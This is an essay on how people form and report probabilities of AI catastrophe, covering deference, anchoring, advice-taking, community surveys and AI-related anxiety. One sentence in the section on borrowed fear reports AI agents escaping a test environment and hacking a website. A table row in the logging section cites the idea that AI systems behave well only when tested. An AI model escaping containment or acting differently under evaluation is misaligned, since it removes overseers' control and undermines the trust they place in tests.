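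Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that Kokotajlo leads, publish two sets of figures and call one "all-things-considered". The figures are for when advanced AI will arrive, not for catastrophe, but they are the clearest current public example of a forecaster adjusting one number to get the other. In the project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Eli Lifland starts from a mathematical model that, with his settings, gives a median of late 2030 for the first milestone, the automation of coding. His all-things-considered median is mid-2032. He chose a later date mainly because the model might contain unnoticed mistakes and because a shortage of training data could slow progress.

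Neither reason is about what other people think. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a later post from the project, defines its all-things-considered forecasts as including adjustments to the models' results. In Bensinger's three-way distinction, Lifland has moved from an inside-view model to a private signal. What he calls an all-things-considered forecast may therefore be mostly what Aird would call an independent impression. Hinton's 10 to 20 percent is a different kind of estimate, although both men could fairly claim to have considered everything.

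Kokotajlo kept the model's median but widened his forecast in both directions, giving weight to his own intuition, trends in AI companies' revenue and some private information. He uses other people's opinions earlier, to help decide whether to investigate, and then trusts what he finds. He thinks a detailed model is worth using only after asking simpler questions, including whether serious experts take the possibility seriously.

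The project's history of its own forecasts describes the influence of other people more openly than most. In 2021 Lifland's median for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at nearly all mental work, was 2060. He discounted shorter forecasts because he thought people drawn to AI safety lean towards them. By mid-2024 he had moved from 2038 to 2035, at least partly, he thinks, because he was spending a lot of time around people with shorter timelines. He doesn't say whether their arguments persuaded him or whether he was influenced just by being around them. His colleague Kokotajlo moved his median from 2027 to 2028 in early 2025, mainly because he found an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic convincing.

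Newspapers misreported these forecasts despite their careful labels. According to the AI Futures Project, several compared the year it had named in 2025 as most likely with a median from its newer model, which made its views seem to have changed more than they had. Some also reported the default forecast on the project's website as Kokotajlo's, when it came from Lifland's settings. The project then changed the default. The website had said whose settings it used, so a careful reader could have caught that mistake. The first mistake was harder to avoid because the project admits that it hadn't reported its older medians very prominently.

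Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, describes how deferring to other people changes his forecast. In 2026 he gave a 25 percent chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and 50 percent within five. He usually states probabilities "somewhat closer to my non-deference view" to avoid setting off cascades of deference. After deferring, his forecast is a bit wider and its median a bit later, though he thinks the difference is small. He also says he can't fully separate the two views, because he formed his own by talking to many people.

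Greenblatt's published number is therefore a mixture that leans towards his impression, whereas Hinton gives the public his all-things-considered figure and mostly keeps his impression to himself. A journalist who listed their estimates together would be comparing two kinds of number, even if both had answered the same question.

### Who defers to whom?

In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022), Sam Clarke asked people to say whom they were deferring to, and how. He suspected that most people who talk about when AGI will arrive hadn't worked it out for themselves. He worried that everyone was treating everyone else's figures as independent when the knowledge behind them came from perhaps ten people. One of his model answers was to say that you defer to a named researcher because she seems to have studied the question most. Another was to admit that you have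 no independent view and don't know whom to trust. He thought discussions of p(doom) would benefit from the same habit.

Evan Gaensbauer gave a good example of the problem in the replies. He recalled that in 2018 more than a dozen people told him that AI would soon reach a certain capability. When he asked why, they said that smart people they trusted thought so. He talked to a couple of those people, who had also heard it from smart people, and from Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind. The forecast came true about a year later, but the people who first told him about it had given him little more than Hassabis's opinion, and almost none of them could explain the reasoning behind it.

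In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, Clarke asked users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong whom they deferred to most, second most and third most on AI timelines. *Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke 2023) reports the answers of the 91 respondents. The two most common were "myself" and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy who had estimated when AI would become transformative by comparing computers with brains. Each came up at least twice as often as any other answer. Kokotajlo, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, came next. Weighting first choices more heavily than third choices made little difference.

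Respondents could consistently name both themselves and Cotra, since an all-things-considered credence can combine their own view with hers. But the survey didn't ask how much weight they gave each name, so we can't tell how far deferring moved anyone's number. Anyone could respond, so the sample probably wasn't representative even of the two forums. Clarke conceded that the line between deferring and having an independent impression is vague, and respondents may have differed over how long you must examine an argument before it counts as your own. A commenter suggested that the survey measured whom people claim to defer to, since people take pride in having their own views. Clarke suspected that some of the people named less often were deferring to those named more often, which would mean more deference than the answers showed.

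Around the same time, staff at Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, rated how far they trusted the main published forecasts. They warned that their ratings didn't necessarily reflect their all-things-considered timelines. One of Clarke's readers noted that Epoch's staff gave less weight to Cotra than Clarke's respondents did, and more to the forecasting website Metaculus and to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters. So even groups that followed the subject closely differed in whom they trusted.

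Both sets of answers are out of date, since AI and people's forecasts have changed enormously since 2022. Nobody seems to have repeated Clarke's survey or asked the same question about p(doom). One of Clarke's commenters, aaron_mai, suggested a promising experiment. Researchers would ask people for a probability, show them someone else's, ask again, and compare the change with what the rule of multiplying odds implies. This would measure how much people defer, which Clarke's survey couldn't do.

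### The 2026 summit survey

A newer survey asked about catastrophe itself. It covered attendees of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for leaders of the field. In February 2026 the organisers asked them for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The 59 people who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25 percent and a mean of 34 percent. Answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent, with the middle half between 14 and 50 percent. Nine people said 70 percent or more.

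The question didn't specify whether respondents should give an independent impression or an all-things-considered credence. Their published comments are about what "disempowerment" means, and one respondent put extinction below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of disempowerment. The wide spread of answers is a weak clue. If the attendees had regarded one another as peers and deferred heavily to one another, their answers should have been close together, so most of them probably gave something nearer to an independent impression or deferred to different people.

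The 25 percent should not be taken as the view of experts in general. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, argued that the organisers chose people partly for sharing the outlook of a particular set of effective altruist and AI safety offices, had them read memos by some of its most central people, polled them, and presented the results as agreement among the field's leaders and key thinkers. He called this an echo chamber effect and estimated that the group represented maybe 30 percent of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. His main example was about priorities. Attendees wanted more work on the danger of people using AI to seize power, which several widely read memos had argued for.

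An organiser accepted that the event selected for people worried about existential risk, but thought Kulveit's other claims were overstated. The organisers had highlighted some memos at the start but soon ranked them by attendees' votes, and many people had probably answered before reading the memos or seeing the full agenda. Another commenter replied that several groups who take existential risk seriously, including people around MIRI and campaigners for a pause in AI development, don't share the outlook Kulveit described. An attendee thought about half of the commenter's five groups were decently represented.

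The organiser's reply about timing fairly answers the charge that the event itself shaped the results. It is less reassuring about p(doom), because the attendees had been reading one another's work for years before any of them saw a memo. As another commenter pointed out, worried people are also more likely to go into AI safety work, which adds to the problem. In an earlier forecasting tournament that included both professional forecasters and specialists, most estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 fell between almost zero and 37 percent. More than a quarter of the summit's respondents gave an answer above 37 percent, though the two sets of answers aren't directly comparable because the tournament's question left out disempowerment.

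## Can a person keep the two numbers apart?

People who want to hold two numbers face Greenblatt's problem of separating their own view from other people's, because they can't leave out an influence they haven't noticed. They can record what they think before they hear from anyone else, and they can subtract an opinion if they remember using it and how much weight they gave it. Experiments on anchoring and on judges suggest that people are bad at removing other influences.

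### Arguments taken on trust

An Effective Altruism Forum user called Emrik raised the problem in October 2022, in reply to Clarke's request that people say whom they defer to about AI timelines. Some people think they form their own views because they respond only to "gears-level evidence", an account of how something works, part by part. But when someone gives you technical reasons why AI is a certain number of years away, Emrik wrote, your brain may be using the reasons as "excuses to defer to them". You may be convinced because you trust the speaker, but remember being convinced by the argument. Emrik thought such evidence is nearly always "disguised testimonial evidence", at least to some degree. Clarke replied that he had often done this himself.

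Emrik gave two personal examples. When Emrik read Yudkowsky's essays in 2014 and 2015, the case for fearing AI made sense, but Emrik was mostly deferring to Yudkowsky, who seemed much smarter about such things. More recently, Emrik came to expect advanced AI sooner after hearing several people say it was coming soon, and then had to guess at their reasons.

The arguments that reach you have also been filtered, so trust is only part of the problem. Emrik suggested asking whether the person you are talking to would give you the counterarguments if they knew them, and how you came to be talking to that person. Suppose ten equally good arguments bear on AI catastrophe, five on each side, and each worrying argument doubles your odds while each reassuring one halves them. If you start at 5 percent and hear all ten, you end at 5 percent. If you hear only the five worrying ones, you end at 63 percent,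 even if you carefully check each one yourself. If you hear only the five reassuring ones, you end below 0.2 percent.

Emrik also described people who throw out their own model of how AI will develop and adopt the estimate of someone they think is smarter. The new estimate may be a little more accurate, but they no longer have a model they could use to decide when to change it. Holding two beliefs is meant to prevent this, but Emrik objected that doing so is "often hard and confusing" and that the two beliefs "bleed into each other over time".

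A respondent to Clarke's deference survey said much the same after seeing the results. They couldn't remember whether they had claimed an "inside view" but thought they probably had, and suspected they had been too eager to do so. They said they really had confusion, some disagreements with other people's methods, an unprincipled weighing of other people's forecasts, and intuitions that came at least as much from spending time with a group as from evidence. Even the views that felt like their own drew heavily on the dates given by Ajeya Cotra and Daniel Kokotajlo, forecasts they would give less weight if they were seeing them for the first time.

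These are two people's accounts of their own minds, and Emrik's "nearly always" is probably too strong. If you can answer an objection that the author of an argument never discussed, you understand something about the argument and aren't only trusting its author. Emrik also softened the claim that responding to someone's technical evidence "constitutes" deferring, changing the wording to "can constitute". Still, neither account flatters the person who gave it, and psychologists have measured similar effects in experiments.

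### Can people disregard what they know?

In 1994 the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke gave the name "mental contamination" to cases in which unconscious or uncontrollable mental processes leave people with judgements they don't want. *A New Look at Anchoring Effects* (Wilson, Houston and colleagues, 1996) restates their conditions for correcting such a judgement. A person must be aware of the bias, want to correct it, know its direction and size, and have enough control over their response to adjust it. Someone who spends time among worried people may meet every condition except knowing the bias's size. They may know that their friends' influence has raised their own p(doom), but not whether by two points or twenty.

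Anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to end up close to a number the person has just considered, is a well-studied example. *What have I just done?* recounts a case in which people who were first asked whether the Mississippi was longer or shorter than 2,000 miles gave higher estimates of its length than people who were first asked about 70 miles. They knew these figures were wrong, but the figures still affected their answers.

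Wilson and colleagues tested whether warnings help people resist the influence of a number they have just seen. They asked 408 students who knew little about the subject to estimate how many doctors the local phone book listed. Most students first copied an ID number and said whether there were more or fewer doctors than that. Seven groups were also warned that a number in their heads could affect their answers. Some groups read the warning before they saw the ID number and others afterwards, and some read exactly how the ID number might mislead them. Every group that saw the number guessed significantly higher than students who saw none, and no warned group did significantly better than the group that saw the number without a warning. One group read the warning after making estimates that averaged 745, and they lowered their estimates, but not by enough.

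Many students didn't notice the effect. Those who said the ID number had made no difference guessed 365 on average, while students who never saw a number guessed 219. The students also thought the number had affected other people more than themselves. In a smaller experiment with 58 students, a prize for accuracy didn't reduce the effect of the anchor. Students competing for the prize on this question thought they were less affected than other people, while the rest thought they were more affected. Only 22 of the 58 saw an anchor, so this is weak evidence that trying hard to be impartial can make people more confident in their impartiality without making them more impartial.

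Warnings have worked in some other settings. Econlib's *Overcoming Bias* (2010) quotes Wilson and Brekke's review, in which awareness removed the bias in some studies and led people to correct too little in others. Epley and Gilovich (2005) argued in *When Effortful Thinking Influences Judgmental Anchoring* that the anchor's source matters. If someone asks you when vodka freezes, you may start from a temperature you already know and adjust. According to Norris (2019), a warning made Epley and Gilovich's 48 participants adjust further from starting points they had supplied themselves, but not from numbers the experimenter gave them. Another person's p(doom) is like a number from the experimenter, so a warning probably won't help much.

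Courts face a similar problem when jurors hear inadmissible evidence. The judge tells them to disregard it, which is much like asking them to go back to an independent impression. Judge Learned Hand called this a "mental gymnastic" beyond the powers of jurors or anybody else. A review of 48 studies with 8,474 participants found that inadmissible evidence reliably affects verdicts and that telling jurors to ignore it doesn't effectively remove its influence.

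Even judges, who are supposed to be better at ignoring information, had trouble doing so in *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* by Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski. The study tested 265 judges at five judicial conferences, comparing the decisions of those who had seen a piece of inadmissible information with the decisions of those who hadn't. Even when they had ruled the information inadmissible themselves, the judges had trouble disregarding a demand made during settlement talks, a conversation between a lawyer and client, the sexual history of an alleged rape victim, a plaintiff's criminal record, and information the government had promised not to use.

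Judges did better in two kinds of case. They could ignore what a search had turned up when deciding whether there had been good grounds for it, and they could ignore a statement police had obtained by violating a defendant's right to a lawyer. Bauer (2011), in *Smart people (like smart lawyers) can come up with very good explanations*, reports that in a case with a suppressed statement, 20.7 percent of the judges who knew about the statement convicted, compared with 17.7 percent of those who didn't. The difference was not significant.

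From earlier research, Wistrich and colleagues concluded that people are better able to disregard information if they don't need it to reach a sound decision, it isn't vivid or emotional, they aren't busy with other mental work, and above all, they have reason to doubt it. Expert estimates of human extinction meet few of these conditions. They are emotional, and most people have little else to go on. They also usually come from people whose opinions deserve some weight, which is why they belong in the all-things-considered credence. The judges' failures mostly involved information that was likewise relevant to the question but that they weren't allowed to use.

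### Why people also discount advice

Psychologists who study advice have found something that looks like the opposite. In their usual experiment, a participant estimates some quantity, sees an adviser's estimate, and may then revise their own. The weight of advice is how far the participant moves as a share of the distance to the adviser:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

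The woman in the earlier example had an impression of 8 percent and moved to 15 percent when she heard researchers say 30. Her weight of advice was 7/22, or about 32 percent.

A meta-analysis of 129 datasets with 17,296 participants found that people gave advice an average weight of 39 percent when combining it with their own estimate. If the adviser is as good at estimating as they are, a weight of 50 percent would usually give more accurate answers, so most people give their own estimate too much weight. Participants gave 48 percent to advisers they thought were good and 32 percent to advisers they thought were poor. The true average may be lower than 39 percent, because weak results appear to be missing from the published studies. When participants knew nothing about the adviser, they gave 35 percent for questions with a definite answer and 55 percent for subjective or uncertain ones.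 The risk of AI catastrophe is extremely uncertain, so people may discount advice about it less than the overall average suggests.

People also choose which advice to discount. When Ilan Yaniv, a psychologist at the Hebrew University, showed participants several opinions, they gave weight to the ones close to their own and ignored the distant ones. Someone who behaves like this and puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 5 percent will listen to a peer who says 10 percent and dismiss one who says 50.

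The advice results don't contradict the anchoring results, because the advice experiments measure only what happens after the first estimate. Researchers treat that estimate as the participant's own, and for most questions about calories or distances it probably is. But in a community that constantly discusses p(doom), other people's opinions have already influenced the first estimate.

Suppose a man would have put the chance of catastrophe at 3 percent if he had never met anyone who worried about it. After a year among people who say 30 percent, his impression has drifted to 10 percent without his noticing. He then asks a friend, who also says 30 percent, and he moves 39 percent of the way there, to about 18 percent. An experimenter who started measuring at 10 percent would say that he discounted his friend's advice, but he has moved 55 percent of the way from 3 percent to 30. He has also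 counted the same opinion twice, once in his impression and once in his adjustment.

One explanation for why people discount advice is that they know their own reasons better than an adviser's. If so, it is even harder to keep the two numbers apart, because an argument that someone accepted on trust a year ago now feels like one of their own reasons and gets the same extra weight. In other experiments, advice improved the first estimates that participants made afterwards, before they received any new advice. This kind of influence can therefore be useful, but it makes the later estimates less independent.

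### Writing a number down first

The simplest remedy is to write down your own number before looking at anyone else's. *Pushing away from representative advice* (Rader, Soll and Larrick, 2015) reports five studies comparing people who formed a judgement before seeing advice with people who saw the advice first. Those who saw the advice first tended to adjust away from it, so fewer of their estimates ended up close to it. The Association for Psychological Science's summary, *Some Advice on Advice*, adds that those who judged first were more accurate. They were less influenced by bad advice and didn't push back against good advice. Both groups did better than people who got no advice.

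People might become attached to a number once they write it down. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, asked 67 students to estimate the calories in various foods. Half gave their own estimate and then saw five other people's. The rest saw six estimates for a food identified only by a letter, so they couldn't form their own opinion. The students who knew the food kept their first answer 52.5 percent of the time, and their final answers were off by 76 calories on average. Those who didn't know it were off by 66, although they were less confident. The plain average of the six estimates was off by about 55.

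In a second study, the students who knew the food saw the six estimates without first giving their own, and their error was again 76 calories. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel take this to mean that people form a private estimate whether or not anyone asks for it. If so, writing it down does little extra harm, and it preserves a figure that would otherwise change unnoticed. Students can estimate calories without knowing the food, but nobody can form an opinion about AI catastrophe without knowing the question, so it is probably best to make your own estimate before seeing other people's.

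The technique works only if you use it before you see another figure, and many people now first hear of the question together with somebody's answer. Someone who learned about AI risk from a headline giving a 10 percent chance of human extinction can't record a number from before they read it. You can still use the technique on smaller questions. Even if you have seen Nate Soares's overall 77 percent, you may never have seen anyone's probability for a particular step in Joe Carlsmith's argument, such as whether people will have strong incentives to build advanced AI. You could write down your own figure for each step before opening the reviews, though an overall figure you already have in mind could still tempt you to choose probabilities for the steps that multiply to it.

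### Logging changes and imagining a retraction

Another remedy is to keep a log of what changed your number. Buck Shlegeris, writing as Buck (2020), in *Some thoughts on deference and inside-view models*, thinks it healthy to have a map of the steps in an argument that you haven't worked through or are taking on faith. The woman from the earlier example might keep a log like this:

| Date | Independent impression | All-things-considered credence | Cause | Taken on trust |
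| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 March | 5 percent | 5 percent | Several papers on AI risk | The papers' results |
| 10 March | 8 percent | 8 percent | A friend's argument that an AI system could behave well only in tests | That systems can notice tests |
| 17 March | 8 percent | 15 percent | Three researchers who say 30 percent | Their judgement |
| 2 June | 12 percent | 18 percent | None she can name | Unknown |

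The first three rows show her which parts of her numbers rest on other people. In the last row, her impression rose by four points without any argument she can identify. This is what unnoticed influence would look like, though she may have forgotten a good reason for the change. Without the log, she would probably have assumed that she had thought 12 percent all along.

A log can list only the causes a person notices or suspects, and the students who reported no effect from an ID number would have left it out. So it helps to ask, for each entry, how the number would change if the source recanted. Suppose the woman imagines that her friend no longer believes the argument. If she would go back from 8 percent to 6, then two of the three points she gained came from trust in her friend, and only one from the argument. Her friend may have found a flaw she has missed, which is a good reason to lower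 her all-things-considered credence. But on Aird's definition, her friend's change of mind shouldn't affect her independent impression until she hears what the flaw is.

A public change in someone's forecast can sometimes show who has been deferring to them. When Kokotajlo moved his median date for AGI from 2027 to 2028, anyone who made the same change on hearing of his, without reading his argument, had been deferring to him.

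Research on discredited information gives this test some support. Wistrich and colleagues cite an experiment in which telling people to disregard incriminating information did little, while making them suspicious of the motives behind its disclosure reduced or removed its effect. This suggests that imagining why a source might be wrong works better than telling yourself to ignore it. But *Non-Conscious Influences on Consumer Choice* (Fitzsimons, 2002) describes research on a less visible influence, the ease with which information comes to mind. People rely on this ease less if they learn beforehand that it is a poor guide, but it continues to affect them if they learn this afterwards, because they don't know that they used it. An estimate you have heard fifty times would still come to mind easily if everyone who had stated it took it back. The retraction test therefore probably gives only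 a lower bound on how much you have deferred.

### What can be recovered after exposure

A figure you wrote down beforehand is safe, although it shows only what you thought that day. You can also recover an impression from an all-things-considered credence if you know which opinion you added and the weight you gave it. If p is your credence, a is the other person's and w is the weight, your impression was:

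x = (p − w × a) / (1 − w)

For the woman at 15 percent who gave the researchers' 30 percent a weight of 0.32, this gives the correct 8 percent. If she misremembers the weight as 0.2, she gets 11 percent, and if she misremembers it as 0.4, she gets 5 percent. Small memory errors change the answer a lot, so it is much better to record the weight at the time.

You can partly recover from having taken arguments on trust by checking their evidence and looking for replies your friends never mentioned. Carlsmith's reviewers are a good place to start because they disagreed widely and gave their reasons. It would be sensible to read those reasons before their overall estimates, since each estimate is another anchor. This makes the set of arguments you've seen less one-sided, but you still won't know what you would have concluded if you had met them in a different order or from different people.

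You probably can't work out the general effect that the people around you have had on your thinking. They influence which outcomes you think of, which arguments seem to need an answer, and whether 10 percent sounds high or low. You can't measure these effects by introspection, and guessing at a correction can make things worse. In some experiments, mock jurors who heard inadmissible evidence and were told to ignore it overcompensated, favouring the side that had asked for the instruction more than jurors who never heard the evidence did. In a study by Wilson and colleagues, students corrected for the influence they believed in. One group, wrongly told that high numbers lead people to guess too low, guessed 641 doctors, compared with about 490 to 540 for three groups that had received the correct warning before making any comparison.

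You may even be wrong about the direction in which someone has influenced you. In the discussion under Clarke's post, Geoffrey Miller described "anti-deference", in which people reject a view because of who holds it. He suggested that if the AI safety community dismisses a sceptic such as Gary Marcus, its members might respond to his doubts by expecting advanced AI even sooner. Their impression of the risk would then be too high because of someone who thought it was low, and they wouldn't discover his influence by listing the people they admire.

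A person can still report an independent impression honestly under these conditions. The woman with the log could say that her estimate was 8 percent in March, after she heard her friend's argument but before she heard any researcher's figure, and that it is now 12 percent and she can't explain the difference.

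## Does keeping both numbers reduce borrowed fear?

Keeping both numbers might calm some people, but no published trial appears to have asked people to separate their independent impression of AI catastrophe from their all-things-considered credence and then measured how frightened they were. The claim rests on the argument that people get their estimates largely from others, that their fear rises and falls with those estimates, and that noticing where an estimate came from lowers either the estimate or the fear. If any part of this is false for a particular person, writing down two numbers won't calm them, or will do so for some other reason.

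Psychologists have studied parts of the argument indirectly, in people waiting for electric shocks or worrying about breast cancer. Testimony from people distressed about AI and from their therapists can show that borrowed fear exists, but not what relieves it.

### How much fear of AI is borrowed?

In a 2026 Pew Research Center survey of more than 3,400 US adults, 52 percent felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37 percent in 2021, according to Infobae's *Qué es la ansiedad por inteligencia artificial* (2026). CBS News' *How can people manage anxiety caused by artificial intelligence?* (2026) reports a steeper rise among people aged 18 to 29, from 29 percent in 2022 to 55 percent in 2026.

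Most of this concern probably isn't about extinction. Sha Sajadieh, who leads Stanford's AI Index, told the Washington Post that most AI distress is about more immediate problems, and a psychologist at the American Psychological Association described people who fear losing their jobs and, with them, their sense of purpose. In Germany, 3,270 adults averaged 69.6 on a scale of AI anxiety that runs from 21 to 147, according to *Translation and validation of the artificial intelligence anxiety scale in German*. That scale covers learning to use AI, losing work to it, depending on it and finding it disturbingly human, so a person who is very afraid of human extinction could still score near the bottom.

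Fear of AI catastrophe is nearly always secondhand, because no such catastrophe has happened. In the psychiatric review *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, Jo (2026) describes a theory that people acquire fear of AI through bad experiences with it, seeing it harm others, learning about its risks, or just being uncertain about it. Jo thinks media stories, public debates and warnings from prominent experts can strengthen the fear that humanity won't survive. But some people have examined the arguments for themselves, so not all of this fear is borrowed.

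Newcomers' estimates can move quickly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk in March 2026 by Nate Soares, who also co-wrote the paper. Soares spoke for 13 minutes about his book, Greg Kestin put counterarguments to him for about 35 more, and the audience then asked questions. Before and after the event, 89 people chose a range for the probability that AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment, assuming that AI companies go largely unimpeded. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Their average rose by 12 percentage points. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

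Kestin and Soares can't show whether the newcomers followed an argument or trusted a confident speaker. The newcomers' confidence in their answers also rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, so many probably came to regard the new figure as their own. Before the talk, people's estimates had little to do with how much they knew, and the median for the whole audience was already in the range around 50 percent. That is a high figure for people who had heard little of the case for it. Some had probably picked it up from others, and some may have guessed. The survey didn't measure how frightened anyone was.

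The only evidence for that is testimony. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) summarises a post by a young person whose anxiety grew after reading discussions of AI risk, including experts' comments on extinction. The writer panicked about the future, feared for their family and felt that life had lost its meaning. Asharq Al-Awsat's *«اكتئاب الذكاء الاصطناعي» يتسرب إلى عيادات العلاج النفسي* describes a 32-year-old mother of three in New Hampshire who thought about AI almost constantly for several days. She had read the latest predictions of doom, but forecasts were only part of the cause, because she had also learned that people use AI to make sexual images of others without their consent. She has obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), in which unwanted thoughts recur and people feel driven to repeat actions that ease them. In *Reassurance Robots*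 (2026), a study of posts about AI and OCD, 16 of the posts about AI obsessions (46 percent) concerned existential fears. One person who had been reading the news worried that AI would destroy the world.

Therapists have reported more anxiety about AI since Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 brought researchers' estimates to a mass audience. Two who treat anxiety told CBS News that more of their clients were worried about AI, though they gave no numbers. Rachel Wood, a therapist who trains others, asked a workshop of psychologists in Oregon whether clients raised existential fears about AI, and about half said yes. Her own clients' fears include grief over irreversible change and doubts about their own worth, so "existential" doesn't always mean extinction. The Week's *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* and Asharq Al-Awsat both quote a Silicon Valley therapist who says she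 has never seen an existential threat like this in her career. The Week credits the New York Times for the remark, so the two quotations are one piece of evidence.

Coxon's post gave readers very little to examine. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that it was vague, offered no proof, and was therefore more likely to create anxiety than change. A friend who covers the arts had asked Forlini what to do about the coming AI apocalypse, and she found no answer in the post. For people like her friend, the fear was probably almost entirely borrowed. Other readers had something more concrete to go on, since they already knew that AI agents at OpenAI had escaped their test environment and hacked the website Hugging Face.

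### Does fear rise and fall with the estimate?

Fear depends much less on probability than the argument for keeping two numbers assumes. Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001) argue in *Risk as Feelings* that people judge a risk and have feelings about it at the same time, and that the feelings can conflict with the judgement. The judgement depends mostly on how likely and how bad the outcomes are, while feelings also depend on how vividly a person can picture the outcome and how soon it might happen. Many people are terrified of flying but relaxed in cars, even though they know cars are more dangerous.

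In the clearest experiments, participants waited through a countdown that might end in a painful electric shock. The experimenters told them how strong the shock would be and how likely it was, and measured their heart rate and skin conductance. Participants reacted more when they expected a stronger shock, but the probability made no difference unless it was zero. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that fear may respond to the possibility of harm rather than its probability.

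What people say they would pay shows a similar pattern. *Probability Neglect* (Sunstein 2002) describes an experiment in which Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay to avoid a bad outcome. To avoid a $20 loss, the median person would pay $1 if the chance was 1 percent and $18 if it was 99 percent. To avoid a painful shock, the median person would pay $7 at 1 percent and $10 at 99 percent. Sunstein argues that people with strong emotions about an outcome focus on how bad it is and largely ignore how likely it is, which he calls probability neglect.

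The probability of a bad outcome can affect people's decisions without much affecting their worry. In another study that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, people named the most they would pay for various risky investments and rated how worried they would be while waiting for the result. The prices depended on the probability of a loss, but the worry hardly did. Someone might likewise use their all-things-considered credence sensibly when choosing a career or a pension, yet be just as frightened by a credence of 10 percent as by one of 20 percent.

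Sunstein quotes John Weingart's remark that for people predisposed to worry, "degrees of unlikeliness seem to provide no comfort" unless somebody can prove that the harm is impossible, which nobody can do for AI catastrophe. If fear of AI catastrophe works this way, most of it arrives when a person first takes the possibility seriously.

The imagined scene may affect fear more than the number does. In one experiment, people would pay more for flight insurance against death from terrorism than for insurance against death from any cause, which includes terrorism. Terrorism is easier to picture than "any cause". A detailed story in which an AI system releases a virus might frighten someone more at 2 percent than a bare statement about human extinction does at 10. Writing down two numbers doesn't change the story. Dates probably matter too, since feelings respond to how soon a danger might arrive,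 and Coxon wrote of the end of this decade.

These findings leave open the possibility that estimates affect fear. Sunstein accepts that large differences in probability often matter, though less than they should. His own experiment, which gave modest support to the theory, asked 83 law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. When the cancer was described plainly, a tenfold increase in the risk raised the average payment from $71 to $194. When it was described gruesomely, the payment rose from $133 to $241, a smaller increase in proportion, as he had predicted. The difference between the two increases wasn't statistically significant, though. Most of these studies also measured spending or a few minutes' bodily arousal, which may not be a good guide to months of dread. People who put the chance of AI catastrophe at 70 percent are probably more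 frightened of AI than people who put it at 2 percent, but no study seems to have compared them.

Fear may also raise the estimate. In *What's the Risk?*, a study of about 630 people at the extremes of worry, high worriers gave higher estimates than low worriers of their chances of running into everyday things that people fear, though not of meeting a spider or a snake. The study can't show whether the worry or the higher estimates came first, but Loewenstein and colleagues think that feelings influence judgements of risk. The woman with the log in the last section, whose impression rose from 8 to 12 percent without a cause she could name, may have become more frightened, and tracing other people's opinions wouldn't reveal that.

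### What happens to the estimate when you trace its sources?

Tracing an estimate to its sources can lower it or raise it. Suppose your independent impression is 5 percent and five people tell you 25. If you regard them as peers with separate grounds and take a plain average, you get (5 + 5 × 25) / 6, or 21.7 percent. If you then discover that all five were repeating the same podcast guest, you have only one outside opinion, and the average falls to (5 + 25) / 2, or 15 percent.

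Now suppose that your impression is 50 percent and five people tell you 5 percent. The average is 12.5 percent. If these five also turn out to share one source, they count as one person and the average rises to 27.5 percent.

| Your impression | What five others say | If their grounds are separate | If they share one source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 percent | 25 percent | 21.7 percent | 15 percent |
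| 50 percent | 5 percent | 12.5 percent | 27.5 percent |

Counting a repeated opinion only once moves the average back towards your own impression. So tracing opinions to their sources lowers your number if you were less worried than the people around you, and raises it if you were more worried. An AI researcher with a grim private view, whose colleagues all repeat the same reassuring expert, would end up thinking catastrophe more likely.

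Even in the first case, the estimate doesn't return to 5 percent. The podcast guest still thinks the chance is 25 percent, and unless you have grounds to ignore them, their opinion is evidence. If they have studied the question far more than you have, you might give their estimate three quarters of the weight, which would put you at 20 percent, almost where you started. The overlap is also rarely complete. If the five people heard the same podcast but two of them checked its claims, the right figure is probably between 15 and 21.7 percent.

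People who act on their all-things-considered credence have reason to base their fear on it too. It would be odd to plan your life around a 15 percent chance of catastrophe and then take comfort in your independent impression of 5 percent, which you think leaves out relevant evidence. Similarly, if you think a mole on your arm looks harmless but a dermatologist puts the chance of cancer at one in five, your own impression is no reason to feel relieved.

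Borrowed fear is therefore not always excessive. Other people's opinions added 16.7 points to your estimate in the example, and 6.7 of those came from counting one person five times. You have good reason to drop those 6.7 points and the fear that goes with them. The other ten are also borrowed, but they are justified if the podcast guest deserves equal weight. Because fear follows probability only weakly, you may not feel much less afraid at 15% than at 21.7%.

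### Does correcting an estimate bring relief?

The best evidence on this comes from breast cancer clinics. Many women whose relatives have had the disease overestimate their own risk and worry about it, and counsellors give them a more accurate figure. Researchers have measured both their estimates and their worry after counselling.

Counselling often corrects women's estimates of their breast cancer risk, but not always. At a clinic in Manchester, 12 percent of women had an accurate idea of their risk before counselling and 67 percent did three months later, according to *Long-Term Evaluation of Women Referred to a Breast Cancer Family History Clinic*. In a randomised trial, Lerman, Lustbader and colleagues (1995), *Effects of individualized breast cancer risk counseling*, assigned 200 women to counselling about their risk or general health counselling. The women who discussed their risk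 were more likely to improve their estimates, but about two thirds of both groups still overestimated their risk substantially. Risk counselling didn't improve the estimates of women who were already anxiously preoccupied with cancer. These women most resemble the people whom keeping two numbers is supposed to help.

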